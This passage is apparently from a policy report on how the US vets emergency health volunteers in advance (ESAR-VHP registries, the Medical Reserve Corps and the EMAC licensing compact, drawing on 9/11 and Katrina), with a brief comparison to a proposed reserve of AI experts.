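# Checking emergency health volunteers in advance, and what it teaches about an AI reserve

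## Why willing experts were turned away, and what has to be settled before one can start work

When a disaster strikes an American city, doctors, nurses and paramedics from elsewhere usually offer to help. The people in charge don't know most of them, so someone has to check who they are, what they can do and whether the law lets them do it. This is hard to do during a disaster, so the United States now does much of the checking beforehand, through local volunteer units, state lists of health workers and an agreement between states to accept one another's licences. The agreement dates from the 1990s, while the units and lists were set up in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when far more health workers volunteered than New York and Washington could use.

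### The volunteers of 11 September

St Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan took in many of the first casualties from the World Trade Center. Ambulances began to arrive at about 9:45 in the morning, and volunteers came almost as fast. Psychiatric News' *Psychiatrists Rush to Aid of World Trade Center Victims* describes doctors, residents and medical students lining the hallway from the emergency room to the cafeteria. Suzanne Pugh, who managed the emergency department's nurses, gave her account to a trade newsletter in *Here are lessons learned from volunteers on 9/11* (2002). Off-duty nurses from the neighbourhood came first, followed by agency nurses and nurses who could not get to their own hospitals. Hundreds turned up, some driving from Maryland and Pennsylvania, and thousands telephoned. After a television broadcast gave out the nursing office's number, the staff had no hope of keeping up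 with the calls.

The hospital tried to use these people. Its nursing office set up a volunteer pool, and its human resources staff looked up licences online, so St Vincent's could check at least some of the arrivals that day. It had much more trouble keeping track of everyone and finding work for them. Pugh thought the emergency department was the last place to put an unknown volunteer, who would not know how the department ran and might expose the hospital to a lawsuit. In future, she said, it would rely on current staff and on volunteers it already knew, because using outsiders was "just too difficult and time-consuming".

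After the attack on the World Trade Center, large crowds gathered outside the city health department, a few blocks away, and asked to help. Weisfuse, Marsik and Brackbill recall in *The Public Health Response to the World Trade Center Attack* that the department had no plan for using volunteers, so its staff sent people to the hospitals to give blood, which made the crowding there worse. Douglas Yoshida, an emergency physician at Bellevue Hospital, told Relias Media's *Prepared for the unthinkable* that when a seriously ill patient did come in, so many doctors stood around the stretcher that they got in the way of care. Other volunteers went straight to the ruins. Some of Bellevue's trainee doctors were nearly trampled there two days later, when people fled a building that threatened to collapse. Crane writes in *September 11, 2001* that hundreds of physicians and other medical staff raced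 to the scene and to nearby hospitals, and that many more were turned away.

Volunteers were turned away in large part because there were few patients. Hospitals treated 790 survivors in the first two days, according to Weisfuse and colleagues, and nearly all of the 2,617 people who died were killed at the site. Patients had stopped arriving at St Vincent's by early afternoon. Pugh thought the hospital might have used the offers of help if casualties had kept coming through the night. A perfect list of checked volunteers would not have changed much that day, so the case for having one rests on the possibility of a disaster with more survivors.

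One group of outsiders did get in quickly. Thirty-three emergency physicians happened to be at a meeting less than two miles from the towers. They identified themselves to the fire department, which commandeered a bus, arranged a police escort and had them at the site less than an hour after the first tower fell. They set up a triage station that could have handled hundreds of people, but it treated only 19. Someone with authority over the site had decided to trust them without using a registry, and it probably helped that they came as a group of colleagues rather than one at a time.

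Officials who looked back on the day mostly described a lack of organisation. The federal health department's emergency-preparedness office, ASPR, writes in *About the Office of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC)* that professionals eager to volunteer found "no organized approach to channel their efforts". The historians Rosner and Markowitz (2003), in *September 11 and the Shifting Priorities of Public and Population Health*, rate the city's public health services highly overall but report that the state's disaster plan, which nobody had updated since the early 1990s, "did not function". Yoshida asked specifically for a system to verify the credentials of volunteer doctors, nurses and paramedics. California officials later made the same complaint about disasters in general. *Managing Health Volunteers in a Disaster* (2008), an account of how that state built its own list, reports that authorities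 had been unable to tell qualified volunteers from well-meaning but unqualified ones, so they risked using unqualified people and failing to use qualified ones.

### Five questions

Before an outside expert can start work, somebody has to answer five questions:

1. Who is this person?
2. What are they qualified to do?
3. Is there a reason not to trust them?
4. Does the law allow them to work here?
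5. Will this host let them in?

Suppose a nurse practitioner, a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, drives from Philadelphia to a Manhattan hospital on the morning of a disaster. She is an unaffiliated volunteer, meaning that she doesn't belong to any organised unit or registry. The hospital is her host, the organisation where she would work.

Her driving licence and her badge from the hospital in Philadelphia are good evidence of who she is. Identity needs checking because, as Marianne Klass, safety director at a Seattle hospital, warned in *You'll need a policy before disaster strikes*, somebody might pose as a physician in the confusion. But a hospital in a hurry may check nothing else. In September 2002 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a standard for taking on volunteers in an emergency. Charlotte Jefferies, a health-care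 lawyer, pointed out in the same article that the standard did not require hospitals to look into a volunteer's education, experience or ability.

A credential is a licence, certificate, degree or work record that shows what a person is qualified to do. Paper copies can be out of date or forged, so a careful checker uses primary source verification, which means confirming the credential with the body that issued it, such as a university or state nursing board, instead of relying on the holder's copy. This is quick when the issuer has a searchable database and the computers are working, but if a university's records office has closed for the day, checking a degree with that office has to wait.

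A hospital may still need to keep someone with excellent credentials away from patients. A background check searches criminal, disciplinary or other records for reasons not to trust a person. These are different records from those used in a credential check, so neither check can replace the other. When California built its list, its counties could license emergency medical technicians, who staff ambulances, without running a background check. The state decided not to register anyone who had been licensed without one.

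The law can also stop this nurse from working. She is licensed in Pennsylvania but not in New York, so she may not treat patients in New York unless New York makes an exception. The usual exception is licence reciprocity, a rule by which one state treats another state's licence as its own.

Even if the law allows her to practice, she has no right to work in a hospital without its permission. Each hospital decides what a given practitioner may do there, which is called privileging. Federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients make the medical staff responsible for the care given there and require each hospital to have a procedure for granting privileges. (A registered nurse without the advanced training would not normally need privileges, but the hospital's director of nursing would still have to supervise and evaluate her work.) Hospitals have good reason to be careful. In California,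 if a volunteer shows up at a hospital and it takes her on, the hospital is liable for what she does, and a court might find it negligent for accepting her without checking, training or supervising her properly.

Credentials, licences and privileges are different things, though people often confuse them, partly because a licence is itself a credential. The nurse from Philadelphia has a master's degree, a specialist certificate, years of experience in intensive care and a Pennsylvania licence. All of these are credentials, because each is evidence of what she can do. Her licence is also the state's legal permission to work as a nurse there. Her privileges are permission from one hospital, and may cover only some procedures. If she takes a job at another hospital in Philadelphia, she keeps her credentials and licence but needs new privileges. If she moves to New York, her licence is still good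 evidence of her competence, but by itself it no longer permits her to work as a nurse.

Emergency planners care most about deployment time, the time from a request for help to the moment the person starts useful work. Settling these questions adds to it. Some can be settled months ahead, such as whether a volunteer has a nursing degree. A registry does this by listing people whose identity and credentials somebody has recorded and checked before anyone needs them. Whether the law allows a volunteer to work and whether the host will let her in are harder to settle early, because the answers depend on where the disaster happens.

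### Three systems

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, or EMAC, deals with the legal side by having a member state that asks another for help recognise the licences of the people who come as if it had issued them. It grew out of Hurricane Andrew, which devastated south Florida in 1992. According to Bea (2005), in *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC)*, it began as a compact that 17 southern states adopted in 1993, was opened to the whole country by 1995, and was approved by Congress in 1996. New York joined only in the days after 11 September 2001, but Rosner and Markowitz found that the state still called in 31 emergency specialists from 18 member states to help with logistics and donations. Even if New York had already been a member, the compact would not have covered a nurse who drove up from Pennsylvania on her own initiative, because nobody had requested her.

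The Medical Reserve Corps mainly addresses the problem of knowing who a volunteer is. President George W. Bush announced it in his State of the Union address in January 2002, and it began as a demonstration project that July, according to the U.S. Public Health Service Commissioned Corps (2012). Its local units, now roughly 700 with more than 270,000 volunteers, recruit and train people before an emergency. Each unit has a coordinator who matches volunteers to the community's needs. Local authorities therefore already know the members who report for duty, as Pugh required of any volunteer she would accept. New York's health department, which had sent would-be helpers to give blood, set up its own unit, which had 9,300 licensed professionals as members a decade after the attacks.

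ESAR-VHP, the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals, mainly establishes what a volunteer is qualified to do. Congress ordered it in June 2002, in the *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002*. It is a set of registries that states and territories run to a common standard. The registries cover 20 health professions, according to ASPR's *About ESAR-VHP*. States and territories check each volunteer's identity, licence and other credentials in advance and assign the volunteer one of four credential levels. Registered volunteers may decline a call without giving a reason, according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a state cannot count on everyone on its list.

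Congress also listed hospital privileges among the things the new system should verify, separately from credentials and licences. But verifying a privilege does not grant one, and the Act gives the federal government no power to set requirements for how states provide licences or privileges. A Manhattan hospital could learn from a registry that the nurse held privileges in Philadelphia, but it would still have to decide what she could do in Manhattan. Its decision might be easier if she belonged to a recognised system, because the Joint Commission's *Requirements for Granting Privileges During a Disaster* accepts proof of membership in the Medical Reserve Corps or ESAR-VHP as one of the documents a volunteer can show alongside government identification.

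### AI reservists

Some people now want to prepare for emergencies involving artificial intelligence in a similar way. An AI reservist is an outside expert who enrols in advance to help a government or an AI company in an AI emergency, such as the theft of a powerful model or a cyberattack carried out with one. Reservists may also need trusted access, which is permission for people who have been checked to use AI models, data or facilities closed to the public. As with health volunteers, most people with the right skills work outside the organisation that would suddenly need them, and checking them takes a long time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the faster routes for hiring experts into the US government routinely take three to six months. A security clearance, the government's decision that a person may see classified information, can take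 a year or more at the highest levels. The institute's main proposal was a "pre-vetted pool of cleared technical experts" whom the government could call up in a crisis. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), ordered the creation of a national security reserve of AI experts from outside government.

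## How a health volunteer is registered and checked in advance

A nurse who wants to join ESAR-VHP signs up with her own state's registry. The registries share a standard, the *Interim Technical and Policy Guidelines, Standards, and Definitions* (2010) from HHS, the federal health department. It sets out what a state must record and confirm about each volunteer, and how the results determine the volunteer's credential level. The standard has lasted despite being called interim. *Public Health Preparedness* (2020), from Congress's audit office, GAO, still used it to describe the registries, and ASPR's *Information for Health Organizations and Employers* lists the same four levels today. New York City, Chicago and Los Angeles County count as states under the standard, so each has to meet it separately.

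ASPR chose the 20 professions by three criteria. Each had to match the government's standard classification of occupations, involve caring for patients or helping with their care, and have credentials that a state could obtain and verify. A state may add other occupations under its own rules.

### What the volunteer enters, and who confirms it

States must offer registration online, although some also use paper forms, according to ASPR's *Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals (ESAR-VHP)*. The applicant enters her legal name, date of birth, address, telephone numbers and occupation. She lists the languages she speaks and any other emergency organisations she belongs to, and says whether she would work under federal direction in a national emergency. She also gives her licence number, its expiry date, her name exactly as the licence shows it, and the hospital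 or clinic where she works. She must pledge that the information is correct.

States don't rely on that pledge for the facts that matter most. The guidelines mark every item on the form to show whether the state must confirm it and whether it affects the volunteer's level. The main confirmations come from these bodies:

| Fact | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| Current licence with no restrictions | The state licensing board |
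| Current work in a hospital, as an employee or with privileges | The hospital |
| Current clinical work anywhere else | The employer, or a professional colleague if the volunteer is self-employed |
| Registration to prescribe controlled drugs | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) |
| No ban from federally funded health programs | The state, by searching a federal exclusion list |
| Professional certificate | The organisation that issued it or, in some professions, only the volunteer |
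| Degree or diploma | The university or college |
| Past experience | The former employer |

Nearly all of this is primary source verification, but the check on identity is weaker. Although ASPR tells volunteers that registration verifies who they are, the guidelines only require a state to collect a name and date of birth, not to confirm them. Identity is therefore checked indirectly, by matching the name to a licence that the board has on file. An impostor who knew a real nurse's name and licence number might get through, so a hospital still has good reason to ask for government identification when a volunteer arrives.

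The state checks every volunteer, at every level, against the exclusion list, and nobody on the list may volunteer. HHS's inspector general keeps this list of people barred from federal health programs such as Medicare, and anyone can search it for free. People are put on it for fraud, for abusing patients or because a licensing board has acted against them, and sometimes for defaulting on a federal loan for their health training.

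Other checks for reasons to distrust an applicant are less complete. States don't have to check criminal records or ask applicants to consent to a check. The guidelines also call for states to look for disciplinary action against members of five professions, including physicians and dentists. The five don't include registered nurses, the largest group of health volunteers in the Medical Reserve Corps. In 2010, ASPR had arranged a source for disciplinary records only for physicians and physician assistants, through the Federation of State Medical Boards, and was still looking for a way to cover the other three professions.

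HHS has also narrowed the requirement to check volunteers' degrees. Its 2005 guidelines required states to confirm a volunteer's degree, but the 2010 version requires this only for some people at the lowest level. HHS reasoned that nobody gets a licence without the necessary education. The change spares states slow enquiries to universities, which would usually reveal nothing new. Applicants give their education and past jobs on the form only if they have no active licence or certificate or are no longer practising.

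Checks go out of date, so under the guidelines states should update volunteers' information and verify their credentials again every six months. Some states check more often. California's registry, which has more than 46,000 members, automatically checks licences and certificates every 24 hours, according to the California Emergency Medical Services Authority's *Disaster Healthcare Volunteers Handbook* (2025). Maryland's registry looks up some licences automatically, but state staff check the rest by hand when they issue a volunteer's badge, according to the Maryland Department of Health's *Registration, Screening, and Selection*. Keeping track of where volunteers work is harder, because someone at the hospital or clinic has to confirm it.

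### The four credential levels

An applicant becomes a volunteer only when the state assigns her one of the four levels. If the state can't confirm enough about her to assign one, it must reject her application.

| Level | What the state must confirm | What work the level opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A licence with no restrictions, and current work in a hospital | Work in hospitals |
| 2 | A licence with no restrictions, and current clinical work outside a hospital | Work in clinics, nursing homes, shelters and similar places |
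| 3 | The licence, certificate or other authority that the state requires for the profession | The profession's ordinary work, with no particular setting named |
| 4 | Education or experience in health care | Basic care that the law does not reserve for licensed staff, and help for clinicians |

Some professions have further requirements for the highest levels. To reach Level 1 or 2 in Maryland, a physician, dentist or nurse practitioner needs a DEA registration that the state has verified.

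The levels mostly record where a person works and how much the state has confirmed, rather than how skilled the person is. HHS describes the typical Level 2 volunteer as having every qualification of a Level 1 volunteer except a hospital job or hospital privileges. It drew the line there because hospital representatives said that, apart from the licence, the most important thing to know about a volunteer was whether she worked at a hospital or held privileges in one. Hospitals continually review their staff's credentials and performance, and Level 1 lets another hospital benefit from those reviews. Until 2010, the hospital requirement for Level 1 applied only to physicians.

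A volunteer can also reach the upper levels without a licence if her state does not license her profession. In March 2006, nine states and the District of Columbia did not license the technologists who take X-rays. Under the guidelines, such places should confirm a certificate from the American Registry of Radiologic Technologists, a private body that sets a national examination. Only South Carolina licensed technicians who test the heart and lungs, so every other state had to rely on certificates. The system can therefore work without a government licence if a body that employers trust examines people and records who passed.

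### Three nurses

Suppose three registered nurses apply in the same state. One works in a hospital's intensive care unit and another in a neighbourhood clinic. The third retired four years ago and let her licence lapse.

The state searches the exclusion list and finds none of the three nurses on it. The nursing board confirms that the hospital nurse and the clinic nurse hold current, unrestricted licences. The hospital then confirms that its nurse works there, which puts her at Level 1. The clinic does the same for its nurse, who gets Level 2. Because the retired nurse has no active licence, she lists her education and past work on her form. Her nursing school confirms her diploma, and she gets Level 4. She may have more experience than the other two, but she can only assist clinicians and give care that needs no licence.

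Small changes in the facts can change these nurses' levels. If the hospital never answers the state's enquiry, the intensive care nurse drops to Level 3, not Level 2, because Level 2 requires proof of clinical work outside a hospital and she has none. The clinic nurse also drops to Level 3 if her employer doesn't reply. The retired nurse would have been at Level 3 if she had kept her licence active. If neither her school nor a former employer can find a record of her, she gets no level and the state can't accept her. But the intensive care nurse would keep her level without a certificate in intensive care nursing, because specialty certificates don't count towards a registered nurse's level.

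Unanswered enquiries seem to be common. Most medical volunteers in Maryland are at Level 3 because, according to the state's health department, reaching Level 1 or 2 takes a more in-depth investigation. The registry can confirm many licences automatically, but somebody has to follow up with employers to confirm a volunteer's job. A nurse at Level 3 may therefore no longer practise, or she may work in intensive care without anyone having confirmed it. A hospital that asked only for Level 1 volunteers would probably miss many nurses with hospital jobs.

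### From a request to a list of names

When a government agency or recognised emergency organisation asks for volunteers, the guidelines set the state three deadlines. Within two hours of the request, the state must search its registry and produce a list of people to contact. The guidelines require software that can search by whatever the requester specifies, such as profession, credential level or language. Staff then ask the people on the list whether they are willing to come. Within 12 hours of the request, the state must send the requester an initial list of willing volunteers with their qualifications, credentials and credential levels. Within 24 hours of the request, it must send a verified list of those available.

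These deadlines are for sending a list of willing nurses, who then still have to travel and be taken on where they are needed. On 11 September 2001, patients had stopped arriving at St Vincent's by early afternoon, so a state that met every deadline would have sent its first list hours too late. The registries suit longer emergencies, in which a hospital or shelter needs more staff for days or weeks. California tells volunteers in its handbook that they are not first responders or a "rapid-reaction force" and that deploying them takes significant effort by county officials.

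Each state must make its registry available around the clock, store a backup elsewhere, and test the whole system in drills. It must also write down how it will activate volunteers and keep track of where they are.

A search covers only one state. In 2006 Congress told the health secretary to link the state systems within a year into "a single national interoperable network" (OpenJurist, *42 USC 247d7b*). ASPR officials told GAO in 2020 that the systems could not communicate with one another. ASPR nevertheless considers them interoperable because they all use the same definitions, so a Level 2 pharmacist in Ohio has passed the same checks as one in Texas. The shared definitions help the person reading the list, but a state that needs pharmacists still has to ask its neighbours to search their own registries.

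### The Medical Reserve Corps

Joining a registry commits a nurse to very little. California tells registrants that membership is not an "active association" because there are no regular meetings and officials will contact them about an assignment only in an actual emergency. The state suggests that anyone who wants to be more involved join a unit of the Medical Reserve Corps.

Each unit belongs to a local organisation, such as a health department, hospital, university, fire department or religious group. Its coordinator may be full-time, part-time or a volunteer. According to ASPR's *MRC Registration Criteria FAQs*, a unit must have plans for recruiting, training and calling out its members, work with local partners, take part in public health and emergency work, and report its activities at least once a quarter.

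Much of this work is routine, such as helping at vaccination clinics. In May 2019, more than 50 units led or joined sessions that taught the public how to stop severe bleeding. Units also respond to disasters, mostly near home. After a tornado struck Jacksonville, Alabama, in March 2018, 90 members of one unit ran first aid stations, stocked supplies and cleared debris, working about 345 hours in total. Some units specialise. GAO describes one in Arizona that helps survivors of trauma, and one in Durham, North Carolina, that can decontaminate people after a chemical or radiological incident.

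A local unit can prepare for particular jobs, which a list of names cannot do. In 2019 the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which represents local health departments, published a federally funded guide that included sample "mission sets". A mission set describes one kind of work, such as supporting an overstretched hospital, and records who should go, whether they need a licence and what they should have practised. The sample for hospitals includes a yearly exercise on how the facility sorts patients by urgency. NACCHO did not know how many units had completed a mission set.

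#### How units screen their members

ASPR's *MRC Registration Criteria* call for every unit to have its own process for screening volunteers and verifying their credentials. The federal minimum is only that a unit make sure members' professional licences are current and unrestricted. The criteria don't mention criminal background checks, so units and their states and counties decide whether to require them. In California, each county decides whether to require a check and how to run it.

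According to Maryland's manual, parts of which date from before mid-2019, the state health department recommended background checks for volunteers in positions of special trust and for those who deal directly with children, elderly people or people with disabilities. But its registry could not yet run such checks, and officials were still discussing who should need one. The lack of checks was excusable for many of the clinicians, since Maryland already requires a criminal history check before it licenses physicians, registered nurses, pharmacists and psychologists.

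The manual also gives local units little choice over who joins. A unit's administrator should normally accept whoever applies, and should not reject anyone without consulting the state. If an application waits for more than two weeks, state staff accept the volunteer and assign them to a unit based only on where they live. To become eligible for deployment, the volunteer then takes an orientation course, signs a liability and confidentiality form, and sends in a photograph and a shirt size. None of these steps ensures that the coordinator has met the volunteer. A unit knows its members well only if they come to its training and events.

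Units should also recheck members when they deploy them. GAO reports that the deployment checklist in NACCHO's 2019 guide includes verifying members' medical credentials again. The guide is a recommended standard that units can adapt, so the second check is good practice but not a federal requirement.

#### How units and registries share records

A nurse can belong to both a unit and a registry, and in some states she joins both with one form. In Maryland, an applicant chooses a local unit when she registers. The registry checks her licence and assigns her level, and then the unit's administrator receives the application. In California, unit coordinators have administrator accounts on the state registry, as county officials do. Unit members can answer a call as a team, while other registrants go as individuals. The connection may be looser elsewhere, because under the federal criteria units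 work with the state registry on licence checks only "in some cases".

The guidelines also require each registry to record every emergency organisation a volunteer belongs to, so that planners don't count the same person several times. A nurse might be on the state's list, in a local unit and on a federal disaster medical team, and three planners might each expect her to turn up. The record lets them see the overlap, although they still can't know which call she will answer.

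### A suspended licence, an unrecorded skill and an unqualified helper

Suppose a nursing board suspends a nurse's licence the day after the state checks it. California's registry should detect the suspension within a day. A state that does only what the guidelines require could keep listing her as licensed for almost six months, unless she reports the suspension herself or someone checks her licence again before sending her out. The guidelines call for a "verified list" within 24 hours of a request, but they don't specify whether the state must recheck each licence to produce it.

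Once the state learns of the suspension, she no longer qualifies for Levels 1 to 3. She might still qualify for Level 4, which requires only confirmed education or experience and a search showing that she isn't on the exclusion list. She still has her nursing diploma, and the suspension may not put her on the list, or may not have done so yet. HHS designed Level 4 with students and retired people in mind, and a state could presumably refuse her, but the written rules for registered nurses don't clearly exclude her. The guidelines are stricter for psychologists, telling states to exclude any who have an adverse action or restriction on a licence in any state.

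A nurse may have spent ten years treating burns without ever earning a certificate in it. Her licence shows only that she is a registered nurse. She can enter in the registry a specialty she learned through practice and how many years she has worked in it, so a search for burns nurses should find her. But the state doesn't have to confirm either entry, and neither affects her level. The hospital that receives her has to rely on her word and perhaps a phone call to a former colleague.

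HHS is stricter with physicians. Many hold hospital privileges in fields where they have no specialist certificate, so the state has to verify the specialty of those privileges as well as any certificate. In effect, the state relies on a hospital's judgement about a skill that no certificate records. This could work for other professions, but only where an employer formally approves people for particular kinds of work. The national records of the Medical Reserve Corps are much less detailed. GAO found that they did not separate psychologists from psychiatrists.

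A retired accountant can't get a credential level, and so can't join ESAR-VHP as a health professional, but can join the Medical Reserve Corps, which accepts people without any health qualification. In September 2019 it had 75,421 such members, about two-fifths of the total. They can help with logistics, communications and public education, and much of what a shelter needs is this kind of help. When units in New Mexico helped migrants at the border in 2019, their members translated, handed out food and set up beds as well as giving medical care.

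The accountant is also the person the checks cover least. The federal minimum for units concerns professional licences, and he has none. A nurse has at least satisfied a licensing board, which in Maryland will have checked her criminal record. The accountant could be working in a shelter full of children, but unless his unit runs a background check, it may know only what he has told it.

### What the checks do not measure

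None of these checks shows how well a volunteer makes decisions when she is tired, frightened and short of equipment. The guidelines treat disaster training as an optional entry on the form and don't call for any test of performance. Level 1 comes closest to such a test, because a hospital that keeps reviewing its nurses will notice poor judgement. But the hospital reviews them on their own wards, with familiar colleagues and machines, and a nurse who is excellent there may cope badly in a school gymnasium with 200 evacuees.

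A good unit can learn more about its members by running exercises, where the coordinator sees who stays calm and who follows instructions. But that knowledge stays with the coordinator. The federal criteria include planning training, but they list no assessment of judgement that members must pass, and the four credential levels provide no way to record one.

The checks are also little help in predicting whether a volunteer will be free to come. Level 1 volunteers, by definition, work in a hospital or hold privileges at one, and that hospital may need them too in a large disaster. ASPR writes that guilt about leaving colleagues with extra work is one of the few things that hold health professionals back from volunteering. Hospitals may therefore have the most trouble getting the registered volunteers they most want.

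### Members and money

The Medical Reserve Corps has grown since GAO counted its members. In September 2019 its units reported 102,767 health volunteers, of whom 43 per cent were nurses and 10 per cent physicians. Including veterinarians and members from outside health care, the total was about 181,000, not counting the territories. Membership has since passed 270,000, although the number of units has fallen from about 840. Some of the new members joined because of the pandemic. After the mayor of Washington, DC, appealed for help in March 2020, the city's unit received more than 3,000 registrations within weeks.

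These totals are a poor guide to how many people would turn up. Units report their own numbers, and ASPR does not independently confirm them. The data GAO examined also did not show whether members' licences were current. Members are spread very unevenly. In 2019 New York had 12,014 health volunteers and Montana had 17, while Alaska and South Dakota reported none. According to ASPR's *Medical Reserve Corps Activities and Impact by State or Territory 2025*, volunteers gave about 300,000 hours of service in 2025. That is little more than an hour per member, and since some gave far more, many others probably gave none.

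The federal government budgeted only $6.24 million for the Corps in fiscal year 2025, or about $23 per volunteer. NACCHO warned its members that the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed eliminating the program, but Congress kept the funding at the same level. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) again proposes ending it in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Local units could continue without this money because other organisations house them and often employ their coordinators, but they would lose federal grants and probably much of ASPR's training and advice.

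The state registries may face a larger loss of funding. California pays for its registry with a grant from a separate federal program, the Hospital Preparedness Program. The program's grants to states and cities came to $240 million in 2026, and ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would eliminate them.

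## Permission to practise in another state

A registry in Pennsylvania can confirm that a nurse practitioner's licence is current and unrestricted, but she still needs New York's permission to treat patients in Manhattan. State law generally governs licences, as Public Health Grand Rounds' *A Menu of Suggested Provisions for Public Health Mutual Aid Agreements* explains. Joining a registry or a Medical Reserve Corps unit does not change where a licence is valid.

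States also give different powers to people in the same job. In early 2006, 14 states let nurse practitioners prescribe drugs without a physician's involvement, while 33 required some involvement, according to the official commentary in the *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act* (2007), which the Uniform Law Commission wrote after Hurricane Katrina for states to adopt. A nurse practitioner who crosses a state line may therefore lose the right to do part of her usual work, however thoroughly her credentials were checked.

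### What Article V of the compact requires

Article V of EMAC, reprinted in ASPR TRACIE's *Technical Assistance Request* (2019), makes an exception to the licensing rules. A person with a licence from one member state is "deemed licensed, certified, or permitted" in another only if the receiving state has requested the help and needs it for a declared emergency. The receiving state's governor may set limits.

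A licence from any member is accepted. Every state is a member, as are the District of Columbia and four territories, so this condition mainly excludes people who trained and qualified abroad. Article V covers "professional, mechanical, or other skills", which includes electricians as well as nurses. It does not mention restrictions on the licence or past discipline by another state, so the two states have to check for these themselves.

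The request must come from the receiving state, so a hospital or mayor that needs people from another state has to go through their own state's emergency managers. Telephoning nurses across the border or appealing for help on television does not count as a state request.

There must also be a declared emergency. Governors often declare one before a hurricane arrives, so this need not cause delay, but many outbreaks and accidents never lead to a declaration. The National Governors Association pointed out this gap in *Easing barriers to states helping each other in emergencies*. Lopez, Kershner and Penn write in *EMAC Volunteers* that states can sign separate agreements for such cases. Utah made agreements with four other western states for the 2002 Winter Olympics, to protect their health volunteers from lawsuits.

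The governor's power to set limits can bring back some of the paperwork that the compact removes. In its *Protocol for Temporary Medical Licensure for Disaster Response*, North Dakota Health and Human Services asks people who come through EMAC for a document naming them, a copy of their licence card and the number of every licence they hold or have held in any state. North Dakota then gives them a three-month licence. This process is much shorter than an ordinary application.

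### One request, from declaration to repayment

Maryland's help for Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina shows how a request works. Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Maryland had set up a corps of volunteer health professionals after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it eventually sent 165 people to Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans.

GAO's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2007) describes a procedure that begins when the governor of the affected state declares an emergency. The state tells EMAC's leadership that it may need help, and can ask for a team of experienced emergency managers to handle its requests. The affected state sends each request to a particular state or emails it to all of them. In 2005 the requesting and assisting states faxed a form back and forth. The requesting state signed it, the assisting state added what it would send and signed, and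 the requesting state signed again to accept. EMAC's website describes an online version of this process, which ends in a Resource Support Agreement that lists the people and equipment, the mission and the estimated cost.

Maryland started preparing before it had a request. The day after landfall, the state health department told the Board of Physicians to alert its volunteers, and the licensing boards put willing members on standby. More than 300 professionals had signed up by 2 September, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland Medical Workers Prepare for Gulf Coast* (2005). The state's health secretary writes in McCann (2006), *DHMH Rallies to Provide Hurricane Katrina Assistance*, that Governor Robert Ehrlich gave his approval after the request arrived, and the first group flew out on 5 September. Two more groups followed on 11 and 17 September.

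County health workers came to the airport at five in the morning to vaccinate the volunteers. Susan Futeral, who left her job in a school system to go, wrote that the preparation was "nearly as intense as the work itself". The volunteers had treated about 6,200 patients at six centres by 21 September. A group of pharmacists was ready to leave on 7 September but never went, for reasons outside their board's control.

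The first flight left a week after landfall, although at least some of that week passed before the request arrived. Maryland probably saved time by recruiting and preparing standby volunteers while it waited.

Once the volunteers arrive, the requesting state directs the mission. Afterwards the assisting state claims its costs from the requesting state. Reimbursement can take much longer than the mission. In June 2007, nearly two years after Katrina, assisting states were still waiting for about $119 million from Louisiana and Mississippi, 57 per cent of the total. Some had been slow to claim it, and in July 2006 Louisiana had to write to 37 states that had not yet done so. Officials told GAO that the delays made them reconsider how much help they would offer next time.

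### Why private volunteers fell outside the compact

Article V applies to "any person" with a licence, so it could cover a nurse from a private hospital. But Article VI protects the "officers or employees" of the sending state from most lawsuits. That includes police officers and National Guard soldiers, but most health workers don't work for the government. Lopez and colleagues argue that a state will probably not send volunteers who lack this protection, because a patient could sue them and perhaps the state too. Volunteers also can't be sure of compensation if they are hurt, because Article VIII promises it to "members" of the sending state's emergency forces and doesn't make clear whether volunteers count as members.

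A state can get around this by making the volunteers its own employees or agents before they leave. After Katrina, Indiana's governor issued an order that made private health workers temporary employees of the state's Department of Homeland Security, and they went to Mississippi with the same rights as permanent staff. Maryland swore in its volunteers as medical personnel of the Maryland Defense Force, a state military body. They would otherwise have had neither permission to practise in Louisiana nor insurance for it, according to the *Summary of Available State Defense Force After Action Reports*.

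The law is less clear elsewhere. By 2013 Utah could bring volunteers into its emergency forces, which arguably made them equivalent to employees, but it had never used this power to send any to another state. New York's law counted some authorised volunteers as employees for the purpose of defending them in court, but it was unclear whether that would satisfy EMAC. Florida might have been able to class volunteers as temporary state staff. Lopez and colleagues recommend that states settle such doubts before a disaster through written agreements with each other, in which each state names the laws that protect the volunteers.

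In 2007 GAO found that 22 of the compact's 52 members could send volunteers through it, and 16 could send people from private organisations. A nurse could therefore be at Level 1 on her state's registry and still be unable to travel under EMAC if her state had no law making her part of its own forces and its governor was unwilling to sign an order doing so.

### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina and Hurricane Rita, which followed within weeks, led to by far the largest deployment in the compact's history. States sent 46,503 members of the National Guard and 19,426 civilians. By GAO's count, only 26 people had gone to New York through EMAC after 11 September, and about 2,600 had gone to Florida after the hurricanes of 2004. Washington Technology's *Emergency management needs synchronicity* (2006) put the value of the aid in 2005 at $840 million. On 10 September 2005, 52 per cent of the out-of-state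 personnel responding to Katrina had come through EMAC and 27 per cent from the active-duty military.

GAO classed about 11 per cent of the civilians, or roughly 2,100 people, as health and medical personnel. More than 400 members of the Medical Reserve Corps instead supported the Red Cross, and the federal health department activated almost 200. Health workers whom the federal government employs, even temporarily, don't need a licence from the state where a disaster happens, so those who joined the federal response avoided the licensing problem.

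Volunteers without government backing had more trouble. The Uniform Law Commission describes doctors and nurses who waited in long queues for permission, did manual labour instead of treating patients, or treated patients at the risk of breaking the law. Most of the states concerned had issued orders accepting out-of-state licences, but the orders differed, and the storm had cut the communications people needed to learn about them. Northwest Medical Teams, a volunteer group from Seattle, could not deploy for several days because nobody was sure whether its members' licences would count.

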